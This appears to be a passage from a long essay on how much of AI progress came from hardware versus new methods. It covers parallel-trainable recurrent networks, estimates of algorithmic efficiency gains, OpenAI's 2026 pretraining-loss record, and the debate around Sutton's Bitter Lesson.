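A recurrent network can train in parallel if each state depends on the previous one in a simple enough way. Suppose the network halves the state and adds 3 at one word, then halves it and adds 1 at the next. Together, these steps divide the state by four and add 2.5. A processor can work out this combined rule without knowing the state, so it can handle all pairs of neighbouring words at once. It then combines the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on, covering 1,000 words in ten rounds. This procedure, called a parallel scan, was in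 print by 1986.

It works only if the rule is linear, meaning that the rule multiplies the old state and adds something, with no tanh in between. An LSTM breaks this condition because its gates depend on the previous state. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) describes minimal LSTMs and GRUs whose gates depend only on the current word. Mamba (2023) is also linear in its state. One version of the xLSTM, from the group of LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, also trains in parallel.

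Before the transformer succeeded, researchers had already designed recurrent networks that suited graphics processors, though nobody had yet shown that they could compete with attention in large models. Seven months before the transformer paper, Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept only a minimal recurrent step, did the rest with convolutions, and reported speeds up to 16 times those of LSTMs. In September 2017, *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* reported that a parallel scan made such networks up to nine times faster again.

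Removing the tanh makes some problems harder to solve. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained single layers on parity, the odd-or-even problem from the backpropagation experiments of 1986. A GRU and an LSTM solved it perfectly. Mamba2 got 51% right and attention 53%, about as good as guessing.

Danieli's group, at Apple, found a way to keep the tanh. Their program guesses all the states at once, replaces the tanh with a straight line near each guess, solves the resulting linear problem with a parallel scan, and repeats. Three rounds were enough, but the group had to simplify the networks so that each number in the state depends only on its own previous value. The method ran up to 665 times as fast as going word by word, and the group used it to train an LSTM and a GRU with nearly 7 billion weights.

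### Comparisons at equal compute

They compared these networks by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between. Mamba2 had the lowest, at 8.62, followed by the LSTM (9.16), the GRU (9.19) and a transformer (9.55). The recurrent networks also had some components from Mamba that the transformer lacked, so recurrence may not fully explain their lower perplexity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all four networks scored between 23% and 27%, about what guessing would give, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

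Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, made a larger comparison, with 672 training runs of up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs each. For the same compute, the xLSTM always predicted text better than a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. The best networks of both kinds fell close to one line relating size to accuracy, so the xLSTM's advantage seems to be that recurrence takes less compute than attention, which leaves more for a larger network. Beck and colleagues are developers of the xLSTM. They trained the networks mostly on texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute, and tested only how well the networks predicted text.

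A network can predict the average word well and still fail at particular tasks. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on snippets of code that isolate two abilities. One is tracking a state, such as which of five variables holds which number after a long series of swaps. The other is recalling an item from a long list. They used Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, and let it multiply parts of its state by negative numbers so that it could represent a swap.

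| Task | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow many swaps | Falls off quickly | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Recall one of 128 bits | Near-perfect | 68% | Perfect |
| Follow swaps, then recall a bit | Falls off | Falls off | Near-perfect |

The failures have different causes. A recurrent network stores everything it has read in a state of fixed size, so a long enough list won't fit. A transformer keeps the whole list but has a fixed number of layers, too few to apply a long series of swaps in order.

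Merrill and colleagues then trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights, in which three of every four layers were recurrent, and compared it with a transformer trained in nearly the same way. The hybrid trained at least as fast per token and reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens. It was worse at coding after the main phase of training but slightly better after the next phase.

In smaller runs, they fitted formulas that predict accuracy from model size and the amount of training data. The hybrid's data term was 12% lower, a statistically significant difference. Because accuracy improves so slowly with data, getting the same reduction from more data would take about 1.8 times as many tokens. But the hybrid's projected advantage at 10²² FLOPs was small, and its margin of error included zero.

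### What large models use now

The largest models with published weights have moved towards such hybrids. According to *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026), Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 have three layers of "linear attention", a recurrent design despite its name, for every layer of full attention. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Other models reduce the computation that attention needs without using recurrence. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1 uses compressed sparse attention. This method compares each word with only part of a condensed record of the text.

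The main motive is again hardware, but this time the resources needed to use a model matter more than those needed to train it. When a transformer generates text, it has to store the keys and values of all earlier words. By Merrill's figures, one full-attention layer needs 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer needs about one megabyte for a text of any length. But the savings in practice can be smaller than these figures. Lahoti (2026) says in *Mamba-3* that many linear designs still use the hardware inefficiently when generating text and give up some quality.

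### Fit with the hardware or better representation?

Attention replaced the LSTM in large part because it suited the hardware. In Chen's test, the LSTM lost only on speed, and longer texts would have made it lose by more. Hardware probably wasn't the only reason, because Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that transformers also beat a plain LSTM at equal FLOPs, by a factor that grows with compute. If there was a hardware lottery, nonlinear recurrence lost it. Nonlinear recurrence can solve problems that attention can't, but for years nobody could train it at this scale.

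The hardware doesn't explain why attention beat the other parallel designs, because convolutional translators and quasi-recurrent networks suited the same processors and were available earlier. Attention could also look up any earlier word directly, and that ability still seems hard to replace. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that adding even exponentially many linear layers to a few layers of full attention helps little on one task that requires chaining several functions together. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in trained hybrid models, the recurrent layers help build the query while full attention performs the lookup.

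Companies have already replaced most of their full-attention layers to save memory, and would save more by replacing the rest. Habit therefore seems unlikely to be the only reason they keep some, although their software and experience grew up around full attention. Habit also can't explain why Merrill's recurrent network, trained from scratch on only the recall task, couldn't reliably find one bit in a list of 128.

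## Language models, 2012 to 2026: measuring the shares of compute and method

Researchers have also tried to divide the credit for progress in language models statistically, by working out how much extra compute each improvement in method was worth. Their best-known result is that better methods cut the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But much of that gain seems to be available only to developers with very large machines, which makes it hard to credit to either hardware or ideas.

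### Turning lower loss into compute

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. It is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the resources that go into training. A simple version is

L = E + k / Cᵃ

where C is compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E, k and the exponent a by fitting the formula to many training runs.

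The exponent is small, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss, L − E, takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

A small improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to a large increase in compute. If a new method's reducible loss is 10% lower than the old method's at the same compute, the old method would need (1/0.9)^(1/0.093), or about 3.1, times as much compute to match it. This factor is the new method's compute-equivalent gain.

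Historical models seldom allow such a clean comparison, because they differ in size, training text and method at the same time. Researchers therefore add the date to the formula and assume that each year's methods reduce the resources needed by a constant factor. Any improvement that model size and the amount of text don't explain then counts as progress in method. Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, by subtracting the effects of labour and machinery from a country's growth. In both cases the remainder includes everything missing from the formula, which for language models includes cleaner text, more careful tuning and error.

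### What a share of 56% means

Suppose compute grows fourfold in a year and methods become three times as efficient. Together they equal the effect of using 12 times as much compute with the old methods. The logarithm of 4 is 0.602 and that of 3 is 0.477, which add up to 1.079, the logarithm of 12. Compute's share of the combined gain is 0.602/1.079, or 56%, and the methods' share is 44%.

Logarithms avoid a problem that arose with Karpathy's digit networks, where the credit depended on which change came first. Without logarithms, starting from one unit, adding the compute first adds three units and the methods then add eight, whereas adding the methods first adds two and the compute then adds nine. With logarithms the order makes no difference, but only if the new methods triple efficiency on small machines as well as large ones.

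The 56% is a share of one year's growth in effective compute, so it doesn't mean that 56% of the model's abilities come from hardware. If methods had not improved, compute growing fourfold a year would have taken 1.8 years to reach the same loss.

The methods' share is also a poor measure of inventiveness. If companies had only doubled their compute that year, the share would have risen from 44% to 61% with no additional ideas. It does not show why methods improved, either. If researchers found most of the improvements by running experiments on bigger machines, those improvements would still count toward the methods' share.

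### Earlier estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) didn't need a scaling law because they used a fixed target, the accuracy of AlexNet. They found that the FLOPs needed to reach it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. Because the target stayed the same, the newer networks in the comparison used less and less compute. The estimate therefore shows how much less compute someone needed in 2019 to repeat a result from 2012, but not how much the new methods helped the largest networks of 2019.

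Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) derived the 22,000-fold figure for methods from hundreds of language models. They estimated that compute grew by seven orders of magnitude, or ten-million-fold, over about the same period. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 38% of the total and compute for 62%.

Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this kind of estimate may be about ten times too high, because compute and measured efficiency are correlated in the historical data. Dividing 22,000 by ten lowers the methods' share only from 38% to 32%, so the share can look stable even when the gain is very uncertain.

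Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an even wider range for how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls, from severalfold to possibly tenfold or more a year. According to the review, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach's group, based mainly at MIT, ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. In a study published in November 2025 and later revised, they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss, a method called ablation. Krizhevsky's team had tested parts of AlexNet in a similar way.

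The gains were modest:

- New activation functions, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, helped a little, as did new ways of encoding the order of the words.
- Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training made almost no difference.
- Better normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and better optimisers, the rules for changing the weights, helped more. Each still gave less than a twofold gain.

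Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but a network with all the improvements gained only a factor of 7.9 over the LSTM. Some of the improvements presumably solve the same problem, so each adds less when another is already in place. Estimates that multiply published gains will then be too high.

The group also collected estimates for three improvements it had not tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might give a factor of 2. Better text might give a factor of 3, and better tokenisers (the programs that divide text into tokens) a factor of 1.6. Including these brings the total to 76, about 1/290 of 22,000.

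However, the networks were tiny. The figure of 7.9 applies to a loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, a sixth of what Cireşan's largest digit network used in 2010. The missing factor of 290 might appear only in larger networks.

### A gain that grows with compute

A compute-equivalent gain depends on scale if the new method has a larger exponent than the old one. For example, suppose the old method's reducible loss falls with compute C as C^−0.06, the new method's falls as C^−0.09, and the two losses are equal at 10¹⁵ FLOPs. These exponents are made up to keep the numbers round.

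| FLOPs with the new method | FLOPs the old method needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10¹² | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 100 |
| 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |

Someone who tests the new method at 10¹³ FLOPs will find it ten times worse than the old one and may well drop it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute can thus keep people from discovering a good method, as well as from using it.

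To see whether real methods behave like this, the group trained networks of several sizes, up to 29 million weights for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They compared a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four later improvements removed, and a plain LSTM. As compute grew, the loss of the two transformers fell at nearly the same rate, so the later improvements give about the same gain at any size. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At compute levels typical of 2017, the group estimated the gain at about 77-fold.

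They identified one other scale-dependent improvement, in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan's group at OpenAI advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Kaplan's group erred partly because they fitted their formula to small models, where the two rules give similar results. The older rule wasted more compute the further a developer went beyond that range.

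Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the level they assigned to 2023, and added up the gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

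On these figures, two changes account for 88% of the progress in methods that the group could reconstruct, and most of the progress from 2017 to 2023. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the gain could be as low as a factor of 20, which the group compares with a factor of 32 for a decade of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. So a university laboratory with a small budget may have gained more from better chips than from better methods, while a large company gained far more from methods.

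### Does the gain belong to the method or the machine?

The transformer's gain of 352 comes from an idea that is fully effective only on a large machine, and growth accounting has no good way to divide such a gain between methods and compute. In the made-up example, suppose a company adopts the new method at 10¹⁷ FLOPs and gradually increases its compute to 10²¹, with no further inventions. The gain over the old method rises from 10 to 1,000. Methods therefore seem to have improved a hundredfold while compute grew ten-thousandfold, which gives methods a third of the growth. Their share is zero if the new method is used as the baseline instead.

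Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their own curves. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency grew by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stayed at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer. An annual rate of "algorithmic progress" therefore means little unless we know which reference model was used.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how to remove most of this effect. In his illustrative example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the newer model, so the gain from better methods appears to be 3.3-fold. If the company instead uses the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOPs, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result,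 and the gain is 2.5-fold. The first figure is higher because the new methods were used with more compute.

Davidson guesses that AI companies already measure progress every few months, and that their internal estimates are only slightly too high because compute grows little in that time. That seems reasonable for recent comparisons between one model and the next, but it doesn't help with a comparison between 2012 and 2023. Over such a long period, one could compare each year's methods with the previous year's at a fixed amount of compute, then multiply the results. The transformer would then count once, at its 2017 value of about 77, and the later growth in its gain would count as a return on compute.

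*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores on many practical tests into a single measure of capability, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The measure requires no assumption about how capability grows with compute, so a method that helps only large models raises their scores like any other improvement. But converting a higher score into a compute-equivalent gain still requires a comparison with older methods at a particular amount of compute.

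### How solid is the 88%?

Training a transformer with 29 million weights on 20 tokens per weight, roughly Chinchilla's ratio, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The group's estimate for 2023 extrapolates to more than 100,000 times as much compute. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the group made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, but the total of 3,360 is much less certain.

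The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues used a design that would have been available in 2012 and found little published work on how to scale one up, whereas researchers had spent years tuning transformers. They gave it one layer, which did better than two in their tests. But Chen's recurrent translator, which borrowed techniques from the transformer, slightly outscored the transformer itself. Although that result comes from short texts, it suggests that part of the factor of 352 is due to techniques other than attention that recurrent networks could also have used.

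A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the study tested only six changes. It lists many others used in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including networks with hundreds of small experts and training to predict several tokens at once. Both models appeared after 2023, when the period studied ends, so the objection barely weakens the historical result. But it gives good reason not to assume that progress since then has also come from one or two big changes.

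Data is probably the largest omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model recipes with public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, and newer recipes gave 3.7.

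The second figure supports Gundlach's finding that changes to the transformer since its introduction have been modest. The first figure is well above the factor of 3 that his group had considered for data. Different measurements may explain some of the gap, since a text collection can improve a model's answers to exam questions more than its prediction in general. But if Patel and Han are roughly right, about two-thirds of the gain in those years, on a logarithmic scale, came from people collecting more of the web and finding better ways to extract and filter it, rather than from faster machines or new network designs.

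### What would researchers have found with fixed compute?

If methods are valuable mostly because machines keep growing, progress in methods should slow when machines stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that progress in algorithms has historically depended on more compute.

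Compute grew throughout the period, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited large machines and to drop those that helped only small ones. The history shows only what they found under those conditions. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found other methods, as Werbos did when the standard procedure was too slow for his political forecasts.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, offers a partial test. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, from Gundlach's project, reports that efficiency in the contest has improved about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size fixed, compared with 2.1-fold in the group's reconstruction for the largest models. So people do keep finding improvements at a fixed scale, though somewhat more slowly. The contest probably understates what is possible, because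 far fewer people work on it than on large commercial models, but its participants can also borrow ideas that companies developed with much more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed target. This is hard to reconcile with the view that methods have barely improved except at the largest scales. The contest's rate may be lower because participants can't change the data or the size of the model, and training a smaller model on better text is one of the easier ways to match GPT-2.

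### OpenAI's loss record

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate progress from published models and small experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a record of the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki 2026). The loss was measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

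GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce a series of breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, they are equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the later model. Such a small difference in prediction can accompany a very large difference in ability.

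METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The earlier rate is an average over a period in which the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years, until GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes this plateau and dates the new decline from GPT-5.3. It also raises doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokeniser after GPT-4, which could affect comparisons with the oldest models, and concedes that its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact.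 The change of tokeniser can't explain a break in 2026, though, because it came two years earlier.

Under a scaling law, if compute and efficiency grow at a steady rate, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. For the drops to accelerate, compute, the efficiency of methods or the quality of the data must have grown faster than before.

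We can't work out how much faster from the losses alone, because the answer also depends on the irreducible loss. If Gundlach's exponent of 0.093 applied to OpenAI's models, which it may not, a drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would be worth a sevenfold increase in effective compute with an irreducible loss of zero, 130-fold with 0.5, and 1,200-fold with 0.6. Even the right figure would combine the gains from larger machines and better methods.

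### Explanations for the break

According to Huxiu, OpenAI gives some of the credit to AI itself, saying that Codex, its programming agent, contributed to insights about pretraining. Pachocki expects that AI could bring a great many such advances as early as 2027. If AI agents did produce much of the improvement, the division between hardware and ideas becomes even harder to apply, since a company with more computers can run more AI researchers. But contributing to some insights is much less than causing a sevenfold acceleration.

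Cotra and Denain discuss several interpretations of the break and what further data would help to choose between them. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, thinks they left out the most obvious one. gw argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, solving the problem around March 2026 let OpenAI apply two years of ordinary research at once and use computers that it had not been able to exploit before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that spring's model as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

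The plateau before 2026 fits this explanation well. If the explanation is right, METR's break shows when OpenAI used its methods and machines, not when it acquired them, and the rate should fall once the backlog runs out. A similar break at other companies would count against the explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

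Kaplan also points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models with public weights and found that, among those with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best models overall. OpenAI's plateau from 2023 to 2025 was therefore only in pretraining.

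Broad capability indexes show no break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, the text they write while working on a problem. METR presents the hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

OpenAI could separate the effects of compute and methods much as Karpathy did with the digit network. It could train one model with the methods and text of GPT-5.2 and the compute of GPT-6.2, and another with the methods and text of GPT-6.2 and the compute of GPT-5.2. The first run would cost about as much as GPT-6.2. A smaller experiment would be cheap, but it could understate the importance of improvements that depend on scale.

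## Why hardware so often gets the credit

Experiments that separate the effect of hardware from that of methods are expensive and rare, so people who explain a breakthrough mostly argue from history. The best-known example is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

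### Sutton's four examples

- **Chess.** Most researchers tried to program human understanding of the game. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search instead.
- **Go.** Researchers again tried to avoid search by using human knowledge. Some 20 years after the chess match, programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Neural networks, which use even less human knowledge, later did better still.
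- **Vision.** Networks that learn their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of adding human knowledge to their systems because they plan as if their computers will never improve. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project, and adding human knowledge may well be the best way to get results in that time. Over 20 years it grows about a thousandfold, and Sutton argues that by then the added knowledge has stopped helping and may even get in the way.

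He does not claim that faster machines produce breakthroughs by themselves. Search and learning, the two methods he recommends, are ideas that people had to invent and improve. Even in his account of speech recognition, cheap computing helped only once "a means was found to put it to good use".

Chess shows how much computation an algorithm can save. If every position offers 35 moves, looking eight moves ahead (four for each side) gives about 2.3 trillion sequences. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, examined some 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed about three hours for each decision. Alpha–beta pruning, which was decades old by then, skips lines of play that can't change the choice of move. In the best case, it leaves about three million positions, which Deep Blue could examine in 0.015 seconds. Without pruning, a machine would have to be 750,000 times faster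 than Deep Blue to match that.

Sutton's lesson is therefore about which ideas win as computers become more powerful, and it leaves open whether those ideas were already available. Backpropagation is as general as anything he recommends, but its inventors spent years failing to interest people in it, or doubting it themselves. People who retell the lesson tend to give hardware more of the credit than Sutton does. Michael Nielsen, for example, summarises it as a victory for "brute force computation". In Sutton's essay, the phrase "brute force" appears only in a complaint by the chess researchers who lost.

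### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that researchers had only moved the human work elsewhere. People design the convolutions that let a network recognise an object anywhere in an image, choose the rest of the network and the training procedure, and build the datasets.

Brooks gives the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red. An engineer could build in a way of recognising colours under different lighting, or someone could collect and label enough images for the network to learn it. Brooks counts both as putting in human knowledge.

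Convolution is a mixed example. Karpathy's miniature transformer couldn't match a convolutional network on digits. But in 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images, overtook convolutional networks after training on about 300 million images. This supports both Sutton's view that built-in knowledge matters less as computing grows and Brooks's warning that learning that knowledge from examples takes far more data.

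Brooks also doubted that computing would keep growing, because some computer architects reported that the doubling time for a single chip's power was rising from one year to 20. But training compute has kept growing four- or fivefold a year, partly because companies bought many more chips. His advice to count everything a solution requires has held up better. For example, the gains that Patel and Han traced to newer text collections depended partly on people extracting and filtering the text.

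As a compromise, a commenter on Brooks's essay suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. It is hard to know in advance which knowledge does that.

Part of the disagreement is about goals. According to TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022), Sutton wants AI to create a problem-solver from nothing, not to solve problems directly. For a group like LeCun's, which needed to read zip codes in 1989, building in convolution was the right choice, whatever method might work best 30 years later. Sutton accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term.

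Sutton is not sure that language models confirm his lesson, though many people consider them its best confirmation. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models use massive computation but also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. So far, developers have combined the two approaches, training models first on human text and then by reinforcement learning. "More computing wins" is a poor summary of Sutton's lesson if he doubts that the largest computing projects in AI follow it.

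### The last condition to arrive

Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for singling out one of an event's many conditions as its cause. In 1843, John Stuart Mill described a man who dies after eating a dish. People call the dish the cause, although the death also depended on the man's constitution and state of health. Mill noticed that people often pick the condition that came last. He thought this had no scientific basis, because the real cause is the whole set of conditions.

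In an experiment published in 1990, Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram told people about two men who each toss a coin and win money only if the coins match. The first man tosses heads and the second tails. Most participants expected the second man to feel guiltier, though both tosses contributed equally to the loss.

An extreme model from Cunningham and colleagues shows how the same thing can happen with hardware. In this model, an AI system's capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of methods, whichever is smaller. If compute and methods both start at 10, capability is 100. Doubling both always raises it to 400, but the path depends on the order:

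| What doubles first | Capability after the first doubling | Capability after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 100 | 400 |
| Compute | 200 | 400 |

If methods improve first, the breakthrough doesn't come until a bigger machine arrives, and the machine seems to deserve all the credit. For example, Cireşan's plain digit networks relied on backpropagation, which was over 20 years old by 2010, but their result came soon after graphics cards became easy to program.

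The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in 1959 that people instead pick out whatever is abnormal as the cause. Oxygen doesn't count as the cause of an ordinary house fire, but it may count as the cause of a factory fire if it leaks into a process that is supposed to exclude it. What counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. In one of their examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, while an international food agency blames the government for not storing grain.

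Accounts of AlexNet differ in the same way. A computer scientist who takes backpropagation for granted notices the graphics cards, while someone who already owned such cards would notice the labelled photographs. Both are right if the question is what to get next, but that doesn't tell us how much each condition contributed.

### One curve and many estimates

Hardware also gets more credit because it is easy to measure. FLOPs per second mean roughly the same thing for a machine from 1960 as for one from 2026, so anyone can plot the growth. Jeff Dean could estimate how much more computing power his 1990 student project had needed, but nobody can count the ideas it lacked.

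*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes why ideas are hard to measure. One approach is to count papers on language processing to measure the effort behind language models. But transformers use residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, and that technique owes much to work on image recognition. Counting only language papers leaves out such work, while counting all AI papers includes many that didn't influence language models.

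Estimates of progress in methods therefore vary far more than estimates of compute. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all stages of development. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, methods contribute 21% of the combined growth on the lowest figure and 60% on the highest. The figures are also hard to compare because they don't all measure the same thing. A historian has one clear curve for hardware and a choice of numbers for ideas, and can easily build the story around the curve. But steady growth in hardware poorly explains sudden events such as the rush into neural networks in 1986 and 1987.

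### Old papers and forgotten failures

Once a method works, people can read old papers as though they already contained it. Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis now appears in histories of neural networks because of its backward calculation, but he was estimating rounding errors and wasn't thinking about networks. Frank Rosenblatt used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 for a procedure that lacked the slopes that make backpropagation work. If we treat such work as complete, only hardware is left to explain why the method took so long to succeed.

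In a 1975 study of this kind of hindsight, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely from the start than other readers did. Historians of AI also know how events turned out, so they may have the same bias.

People who credit hardware also tend to forget the ideas that failed. The Boltzmann machine is as old as the well-known backpropagation experiments, and Geoffrey Hinton worked on both. It was too slow for the computers of 1985, so blaming the hardware would have seemed just as reasonable. A simplified version had some success in pretraining in 2006, but much faster computers have not made the original a standard method. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort begun in 1982, built parallel computers for logic programming,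 but no revolution in AI followed.

Suppose researchers proposed 100 methods in the 1980s, all too slow to test properly, and two of them work well on today's computers. A historian who studies only those two will find that both lacked fast enough computers and conclude that hardware was the obstacle. Yet the other 98 methods got the same hardware and still failed. A researcher in 1985 needed to know which two to work on, and faster computers could help only by letting them test more of the methods.

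Sutton's examples have the same weakness, since he chose them to illustrate the lesson. A fair test would include general methods that used a lot of computing and lost. One candidate is the network Google trained without labels on 16,000 processor cores, which AlexNet soon outperformed using two graphics cards.

### Who benefits from a hardware explanation

Chip makers benefit most obviously when hardware gets the credit, so it is not surprising that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, credited it with the deep-learning revolution. Companies that want investors to pay for data centres also have a reason to say that computing matters most.

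Rivals of a method can use a hardware explanation to make it look trivial. Seymour Papert's remark that the experiments of 1986 could have run in 1970 served this purpose, since it implied that neither the method nor the machine deserved much admiration. Marvin Minsky benefited from the opposite claim, that computers had been too slow, because it would mean his pessimism about neural networks was reasonable when he expressed it.

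A third group is people who want credit for having an idea early. They can present an old proposal as a finished invention if only the hardware was missing, but if it also lacked good starting weights, suitable data or a convincing demonstration, the people who supplied those deserve a share of the credit. Hinton had championed neural networks since the 1980s, so it flatters him to blame slow computers and small datasets for what went wrong in the 1990s. But his list of causes also includes mistakes in the methods, which is much less flattering.

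People who credit ideas have interests too. Researchers with small budgets would like to believe that cleverness can replace computing power, and Brooks builds robots, which can carry only limited computing hardware. These interests don't show who is right. Papert had good reason to belittle the exclusive-or experiment, but the experiment would still have taken 22 seconds on a computer from 1954.

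### The compute behind a new method

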